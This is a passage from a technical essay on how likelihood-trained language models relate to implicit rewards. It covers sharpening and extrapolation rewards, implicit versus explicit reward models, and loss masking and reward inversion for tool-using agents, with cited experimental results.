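Extrapolation can also go too far. If a strange text's probability rises from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁵, its reward is 11.5, while a good reply that became a hundred times as likely has a reward of only 4.6. A penalty for moving away from the final model keeps the strange text rare, but if the penalty were weak enough, the strange text would become more likely than the good reply.

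#### Combining sharpening and extrapolation

Wang and colleagues use both kinds of reward. They call the drift towards predictable text "triviality bias", and they correct it by comparing the fine-tuned model π_s with π_b, the model before fine-tuning. Each token earns

log π_s + 3(1 − π_s)² · log(π_s / π_b)

The factor (1 − π_s)² almost removes the correction for tokens that are nearly certain. If fine-tuning raised a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.3, its reward is 0.41, although its log-probability alone is −1.20. For a token that went from 0.9 to 0.95, the reward is −0.05, almost the same as its log-probability.

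The correction raised the Qwen model's mathematics average from 48.9 to 50.2 and the Llama model's from 31.9 to 33.6. In the main writing experiment, it beat plain log-probability on all nine benchmarks, though sometimes by as little as 0.1 points, and entropy fell more slowly during training. It also found 35.8 percent of the sentences the judges had marked, up from 20.7 percent. The comparison with the earlier model therefore added information about good writing that the fine-tuned model's probabilities did not show.

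Without the factor (1 − π_s)² and the averaging over tokens, a penalty of weight β would give the ideal policy

p ∝ π_s^(1 + 4/β) · π_b^(−3/β)

This sharpens the fine-tuned model and extrapolates away from the original one. Everything in the formula comes from the probabilities of the two models.

When Wang and colleagues removed the log-probability and kept only the correction, the model scored below the fine-tuned model on every writing benchmark. In *Beyond Imitation*, by contrast, the log-ratio worked alone and the log-probability did not. The two papers handled length differently and used different earlier models. Averaging over tokens keeps the log-probability reward from favoring very short replies. The model before fine-tuning is the earliest possible checkpoint, which *Beyond Imitation* found to be worse than a halfway one. These differences could explain the disagreement, and they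 suggest that whether each reward works depends on practical choices that the equivalence does not determine.

### Spreading the same reward over tokens

Developers like token rewards because they seem to show which parts of a text are good. Hao and colleagues tested whether rewarding each token separately helps by adding up their recovered rewards and giving the total at the end of the reply. The dialogue score fell from 4.30 to 3.99. In *Beyond Imitation*, the same change lowered the Mistral model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 60.7 to 49.8 percent.

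Both versions give each reply the same total reward, so they have the same optimum. The token version is easier to learn from because the algorithm can ignore rewards earned before a token when it updates that token's probability. This removes noise even if the individual rewards carry little information about which tokens are good.

*Beyond Imitation* also tests a variant that puts the soft values back into the log-probability reward. As the paper defines it, this reward has the same total as plain log-probability, up to a constant for each prompt, but its win rates were 8 to 14 points higher. Two rewards that rank all replies to a prompt identically can therefore produce quite different models, so a gain after reinforcement learning is weak evidence about the content of a reward.

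In a more direct example, Li and colleagues took a correct calculation of overtime pay and changed the multiplier on a worker's rate from 1.2 to 2.2. Their log-ratio reward was low at the wrong digit and changed little at most other tokens. A benchmark with many real errors would be a better test, since a single altered digit may get a low reward just because it doesn't match the question.

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses such a benchmark. It studies log-ratio rewards trained on whether a solution's final answer is correct. This training fits only the solution's total reward, and many ways of dividing that total among tokens fit equally well. Gao, Chen and colleagues instead trained the running average reward at every prefix to predict whether the solution would succeed.

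This raised a 0.6-billion-parameter model's score from 25.4 to 39.1 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a method can find the faulty step in a solution. The model's accuracy at picking the best of several complete solutions rose only from 26.3 to 28.1 percent. One reward can therefore rank whole solutions nearly as well as another while being much worse at locating errors.

Likelihood training fits the probability of every demonstrated token, not just a total. But a low probability means only that a token is unusual after its prefix, so a correct but surprising step can have a lower probability than a common mistake.

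### Replies in different words

A useful reward should also give similar scores to replies that mean the same thing. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of reward model trained on the same human or synthetic preferences. An *explicit* reward model scores a reply from the network's internal representation of the whole reply. An *implicit* one uses the log-ratio of the reply's probabilities under the trained model and its starting point, as in DPO.

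In a simple test, researchers wrote four replies that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds ranked the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models remained perfect, but the implicit models were right only about 2 percent of the time. The implicit models had learned to prefer particular words, which reversed their ranking of the paraphrases.

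One-word replies show the cause most clearly. Suppose training raises the reward of "yes" above that of "no" while the network's internal representations stay fixed. The difference in their log-probabilities is the difference between their logits, so training changes only those two logits. The probabilities of "sure" and "nope" may shift because all probabilities must sum to one, but they shift by the same factor. The implicit model therefore learns nothing about whether "sure" is better than "nope". An explicit model can transfer what it learned if its representations of "yes" and "sure" are similar.

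The researchers then trained reward models from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives their average accuracy in choosing the preferred reply.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
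| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in a different form | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit models' performance fell most when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. When models trained on chat judged mathematics and code, the implicit ones did almost ten points better than the explicit ones. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open.

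They also reject the explanation that implicit models are weaker because they must learn to write good replies before they can recognize them. They trained implicit and explicit models to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. The implicit models reached 99.3 percent accuracy on new graphs, compared with 98.0 percent for the explicit ones, yet never produced a correct route. This is possible because the log-ratio can be higher for correct routes than for wrong ones even when the model gives both a very low probability. If the probability of every correct route rises from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻²⁶, the reward for correct routes increases by 9.2β, but the model will still practically never write one.

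This result is about how accurately a reward model judges, so it doesn't contradict the hypothesis of Swamy and colleagues, which is about how well a policy writes after training.

These models all learned from preferences, so their accuracy is little direct evidence about models trained only by likelihood. The mechanism may still carry over. When likelihood training raises the logit of a demonstrated word, it lowers the logits of the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities. If the representations stay fixed, the logit of an equally good synonym that was already likely falls more than that of an unlikely wrong word. With many demonstrations, the synonym should recover because some writers will have used it. For prompts with a single demonstration, any recovery would have to come from what the model learned on other prompts.

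### Results that would separate the readings

The ideal policy for each of these rewards is a reweighted version of one or two existing models, so better scores after reinforcement learning don't show whether likelihood training learned what writers wanted. If sampling directly from the reweighted distribution matched the trained policy, that would confirm that sharpening or extrapolation explains the better scores. Any further gain from the trained policy would come from imperfect optimization or from generalization between prompts, since the reward contains no other information.

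A simple check for mathematics is to count the problems that a model solves at least once in many attempts. Sharpening should raise the average score but lower this count, as in the example with 100 questions. Both mathematics studies sampled 32 answers to each AIME and AMC problem, which is enough for a first test. If the count rose substantially, sharpening alone would not explain the results.

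If a model has learned its writers' reward, judges should also favour the replies that writers give more often. One could test this by estimating how often writers give each of several replies to a prompt, then asking other people to compare the replies. If a single temperature predicted the preferences across many prompts, including prompts where the best reply is rare, one could infer from the probabilities what people want as well as what they usually write. The near-chance results on RM-Bench's hard pairs are evidence against this, though they come from one model.

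A different test uses the level of the logits. Researchers could create artificial writers with known token rewards, train a network on their texts by likelihood, and compare the recovered token rewards with the true ones. The loss doesn't fix the soft values, so it is no reason to expect the recovered rewards to match the true ones better than the log-probabilities do. If they did match better across many networks and tasks, something in the way networks learn would favor the true reward over the others that fit. Neither the equivalence nor the model's probabilities could provide that evidence for a learned reward. If the match were no better, the recovered token rewards would add nothing to the log-probabilities.

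## What changes when tools and users reply

In all the cases so far, the model writes every token after the prompt. An *agent*, a language model that works on a task by calling tools and talking to people, writes only some of them. It might write a search query, receive a page of results, ask the user a question and read the answer. The results and the answer become part of the prefix, although the agent did not choose them.

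While the agent is writing, each token still determines the next prefix. But the token that ends its turn can lead to many different prefixes, one for each possible reply. A code interpreter normally gives the same output for the same program, so the transition is still deterministic, and anyone can find the next prefix by running the program. A search engine, however, may return different pages for the same query next week, and a user may answer the same question differently the second time.

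### Why masking gives the causal-entropy fit

Under the causal-entropy model, the log-probability of a transcript has two parts:

log p(τ) = Σ log π(token | prefix), over the agent's tokens + Σ log T(reply | prefix), over the replies

As before, only the first part depends on the reward. Even though the replies are random, fitting the model with an unrestricted reward therefore still reduces to likelihood training, but only on the agent's own tokens.

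Developers usually *mask* the loss already, multiplying each token's loss by 1 if the model wrote the token and by 0 if a tool or user did. *AgentMath* (2025) masks the outputs of a code interpreter during supervised fine-tuning, and *ReToolSQL* (2026) masks database results during reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, makes it a rule never to train on tokens the model didn't write. These works give practical reasons for masking, such as the risk that a model trained without it might memorize the contents of a database. The causal-entropy model leads to the same rule because it counts only the randomness of the agent's choices.

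Masked tokens stay in the context, so the agent can still read them. Causal entropy also requires this because each choice may depend on earlier replies.

Suppose an agent can search for a fact or guess it. A search finds the right page half the time, and afterwards the agent either answers or declines. Each step is a single token. In one demonstration, the agent searches, the tool returns "found", and the agent answers.

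| Token | Written by | Model's probability | Masked loss | Unmasked loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| search | agent | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| found | tool | 0.6 | 0 | 0.51 |
| answer | agent | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Total | | | 0.33 | 0.84 |

The masked loss is −log(0.8 × 0.9). The full causal-entropy model adds −log ½ = 0.69 for the search result, but this amount is the same for every reward.

The unmasked loss uses the model's own estimate, 0.6, instead of the true chance. Training on many transcripts moves that estimate towards 0.5. Unmasked training therefore fits a policy and a model of the environment at the same time, a connection that *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also draws. If every prefix had its own parameters, the extra term would not change the agent's probabilities.

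Predicting what the search engine returns is different from inferring what the agent wants. If we treated the whole transcript as the agent's writing and used the model's own log-probability as the reward, "found" would get a reward of −0.69 once the model's estimate of its probability reached 0.5, as though the agent had picked that result. The mask specifies which tokens count as the agent's actions.

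### Why reward inversion needs a model of the replies

To recover a reward in this example, we must first fix the soft values that the likelihood does not determine. Suppose we know that guessing and declining both have zero reward. Suppose the demonstrators search 80 percent of the time, then answer 90 percent of the time after a successful search and 50 percent of the time after a failed one.

After a successful search, Q is 0 for declining and log 9 for answering, so V = log 10, or about 2.30. After a failed search both Q values are 0, so V = log 2, or about 0.69. At the start, Q is 0 for guessing and log 4, or about 1.39, for searching. Reward inversion then gives

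r(search) = Q(search) − E[V] = 1.39 − ½(2.30 + 0.69) = −0.11

The agent's reward for a search is therefore −0.11. But if searches succeeded 90 percent of the time, the same behaviour would imply a reward of −0.76. We can't determine which value is right from the masked loss, because it doesn't use the success rate.

Using one observed result instead of the expectation gives a reward of −0.92 if the search succeeded and 0.69 if it failed. The positive value makes searching look rewarding in itself.

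The trajectory-level model instead makes a systematic error. It replaces E[V] with log(½ · 10 + ½ · 2) = log 6, which gives a cost of 0.41. It also implies that 10/12 (83 percent) of searches succeed. As with the earlier choice between a safe and a risky action, it treats a lucky result as partly the agent's choice.

Random replies also break the link between a transcript's probability and its reward. When the model writes everything, the more probable of two responses to a prompt always has the higher total reward. With replies, the soft values no longer cancel completely:

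Σ log π = R − V(prompt) + Σ (E[V(s′)] − V(s′))

The last sum runs over the replies and is positive when they were worse than expected. In the example, "search, found, answer" has a reward 2.20 higher than "search, none, decline" ("none" is a failed search), while the log-probability of the agent's tokens is 0.59 higher. The remaining 1.61 is the difference between the soft values of the two search results. Ranking transcripts by the probability of the agent's tokens is therefore not the same as ranking them by the reward that explains the agent's behaviour.

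#### Estimating the expected value

If a tool takes little compute to run, developers can call it repeatedly and average the results. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) defines the optimal values for conversations with outside replies by a backward recursion like the one for soft values, and notes that developers can estimate them from repeated runs.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) recovers the reward from recorded transitions in two steps. The first step estimates the demonstrator's policy by ordinary classification, which for an agent would be masked likelihood training. The second uses the recorded next states to solve a linear equation for the action values, then computes the reward from them. This requires knowing one quantity in every state, such as the reward of one action or the average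 reward over actions. The theory also assumes a discount factor below 1.

The same paper proves that recovering the reward is often unnecessary. If the environment and the discount stay the same, the own-log-probability reward and the recovered reward give the same difference in value between any two policies. This is because they differ only by shaping, which changes both policies' values by the same amount.

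The difference matters when the tool changes. Suppose an upgrade raises the search engine's success rate from 50 to 90 percent, and the agent knows this. With a search cost of 0.11, Q for searching rises to 2.03, and the agent should search 88 percent of the time. The own-log-probability reward still predicts 80 percent, because under it every soft value is zero no matter how good the search engine becomes.

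Demonstrators' choices can help reveal how a tool works, because they depend on both the reward and the dynamics. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) uses this dependence to estimate the two together, which improved both estimates on a synthetic problem and a transfer task. The choices can help only if the reward class is restricted. With an unrestricted class, some reward explains the choices whatever the tool's success rate, so all the evidence about the tool comes from its recorded replies.

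### Lucky and well-informed demonstrators

Masking does not correct for the way developers select transcripts. Suppose they keep only transcripts that end in a correct answer, and only a successful search can produce one, so every search in the data succeeds. An unmasked model will learn that searches always work, and more data selected in the same way won't correct this. A masked model does not have to predict search results, but it still copies the actions in the selected transcripts, including poor choices that succeeded by luck.

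Researchers met this problem earlier in return-conditioned models, which learn to predict the action that went with a given return and are then given a high return as a target. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) describe a choice between a safe action that always returns 1 and gambles that only sometimes return 1. One gamble loses 2.5 on average, yet a model given a target of 1 picks it a third of the time and averages −0.17, however much data it has. They prove that such a model reliably reaches a target only if selecting for the target leaves the environment's transition probabilities unchanged. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still lists only two cases in which the approach finds the best policy: when the environment is nearly deterministic, and when the target return matches what an optimal policy would achieve.

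A demonstrator may also have information that the prefix doesn't contain. For example, the demonstrator may know which of two folders holds a file and always open that one, so the opened folder contains the file in every training transcript. A model without this information has to pick a folder at random, but it may then continue as if its own choice were evidence that the file is there. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls such errors delusions and proposes treating the model's actions as interventions, so that only the replies count as evidence. In this example, unmasked training would make the error worse by teaching the model to predict that whichever folder it opens contains the file. That prediction would be correct in every demonstration but wrong half the time in use.

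### Experiments on environment tokens

In a real network, the same parameters predict both the agent's tokens and the replies, so training on the replies can change the policy. The experiments differ in how they use unmasked tokens.

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to answer questions with a search engine. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1 percent exact matches on seven datasets with retrieved text masked and 34.3 percent without the mask. A 3-billion-parameter model averaged 30.3 percent with the mask and 26.2 percent without it. *ZeroSearch* (2025) found a smaller difference with another 3-billion-parameter model, which scored 36.1 percent with the mask and 34.5 percent without it.

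The reinforcement-learning loss behind these results weights each token by how much better or worse than expected the attempt turned out. Without a mask, it makes the retrieved text more probable after a good attempt and less probable after a bad one, regardless of what the search engine would return. A lucky search result gets credit as if the agent had written it, which resembles the trajectory-level model's mistake. The results therefore don't show that learning to predict a tool is harmful.

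#### Predicting the replies in demonstrations

Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) directly tested masking in likelihood training in *Don't Mask the Environment*. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 50,000 transcripts of an agent using a computer terminal. Terminal output made up about 45 percent of the tokens. One version of each model trained only on the agent's tokens, and the other also trained on the terminal's output. They then trained both versions in the same way with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at each task, and applied no loss to terminal output at this stage.

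The table shows the percentage of 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 that each model solved in one attempt and at least once in 16 attempts.

| Model | Tokens in the fine-tuning loss | One attempt, before RL | One attempt, after RL | 16 attempts, before RL | 16 attempts, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Agent only | 4.5 | 5.6 | 16.9 | 18.0 |
| 4B | Agent and terminal | 4.4 | 7.2 | 18.0 | 19.1 |
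| 8B | Agent only | 9.2 | 12.3 | 24.7 | 23.6 |
| 8B | Agent and terminal | 7.9 | 11.0 | 22.5 | 27.0 |

Before reinforcement learning, training the models to predict terminal output brought no clear benefit. After reinforcement learning, terminal prediction improved the smaller model's single-attempt score. It lowered the larger model's single-attempt score but increased the number of tasks that model solved at least once in 16 attempts. The standard errors are about 0.5 points for one attempt and 1.2 to 1.4 points for 16, and they don't include variation between training runs. On code-editing tasks unlike the training data, the smaller model's single-attempt score after reinforcement learning was 13.9 percent with terminal prediction and 9.7 percent without it.

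The masked models became worse at predicting terminal output than they had been before fine-tuning, which is possible because the masked loss doesn't constrain those predictions. The gradients for agent tokens and terminal tokens pointed in similar directions at first, with a cosine similarity of 0.83, but were almost unrelated after 10 to 20 training steps. From then on, training the model to imitate the agent did almost nothing to improve its predictions of terminal output.

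It is less clear whether the later gains came from the model learning what commands do. When Zhang, Makhija and colleagues replaced the terminal outputs in the 8B model's training data with outputs from other transcripts, its single-attempt score before reinforcement learning fell from 7.9 to 3.7. When they used unrelated production logs instead, the score stayed at 7.9. Their full results include no reinforcement learning runs starting from either version. If reinforcement learning improved the model trained on unrelated logs just as much as the original, the benefit would have to come from something more general, such as less overfitting to the agent's tokens.

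#### Predicting replies during reinforcement learning

*ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) adds terminal prediction to the reinforcement-learning stage. The agent's tokens receive the usual GRPO loss, and the terminal's tokens receive an ordinary likelihood loss with a weight of 0.05, so the model learns how the terminal responds even from failed attempts. Compared with GRPO alone, this raised the single-attempt score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 2.70 to 5.17 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 5.17 to 10.79 percent for Qwen3-14B. The 14B model also became much better at predicting terminal output in transcripts from a different model, while GRPO alone barely changed those predictions.

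The score on this benchmark rose only from 7.64 to 7.87 when the starting model had already trained on about 15,000 expert demonstrations. When Zhang, Makhija and colleagues applied the same method to their masked 8B model, the model scored 9.6, compared with 12.3 using GRPO alone. Terminal prediction may help most when a model has little experience of the terminal, though the two teams also used different training tasks.

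When the prediction loss had a weight of 0.1, performance stopped improving or fell. At 0.2, some runs collapsed into useless behaviour whose terminal output was easy to predict. The collapse presumably came through the shared parameters, because the prediction loss applies only after the agent has issued a command and so doesn't directly reward the command for having a predictable result.

#### Trying actions the demonstrators did not take

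Demonstrations contain replies only to the demonstrators' own actions. To get replies to other actions, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, sampled several alternatives from the initial model at each state in the demonstrations, carried them out and recorded what happened. They first trained the model to predict these outcomes, then fine-tuned it on the expert actions, using the same total number of training steps as imitation alone.

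The experiments covered three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in eight environments, including simulated households, online shopping and travel planning. The method beat imitation alone in all 24 combinations of model and environment, by 0.9 to 18.4 points. The largest gain was in online shopping, where the smallest model's success rate rose from 41.8 to 60.2 percent. In unfamiliar households, the 8B model improved from 63.3 to 78.1 percent. Trying more alternatives per state generally helped.

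In the terminal experiments, by contrast, training first on the replies and then on the actions was not clearly better than masked training. This may be because those replies came only from the demonstrations. Reward inversion also lacks the outcomes of untried actions when the dynamics are unknown, but all of these experiments used the outcomes they collected only to train better policies, not to infer a reward.
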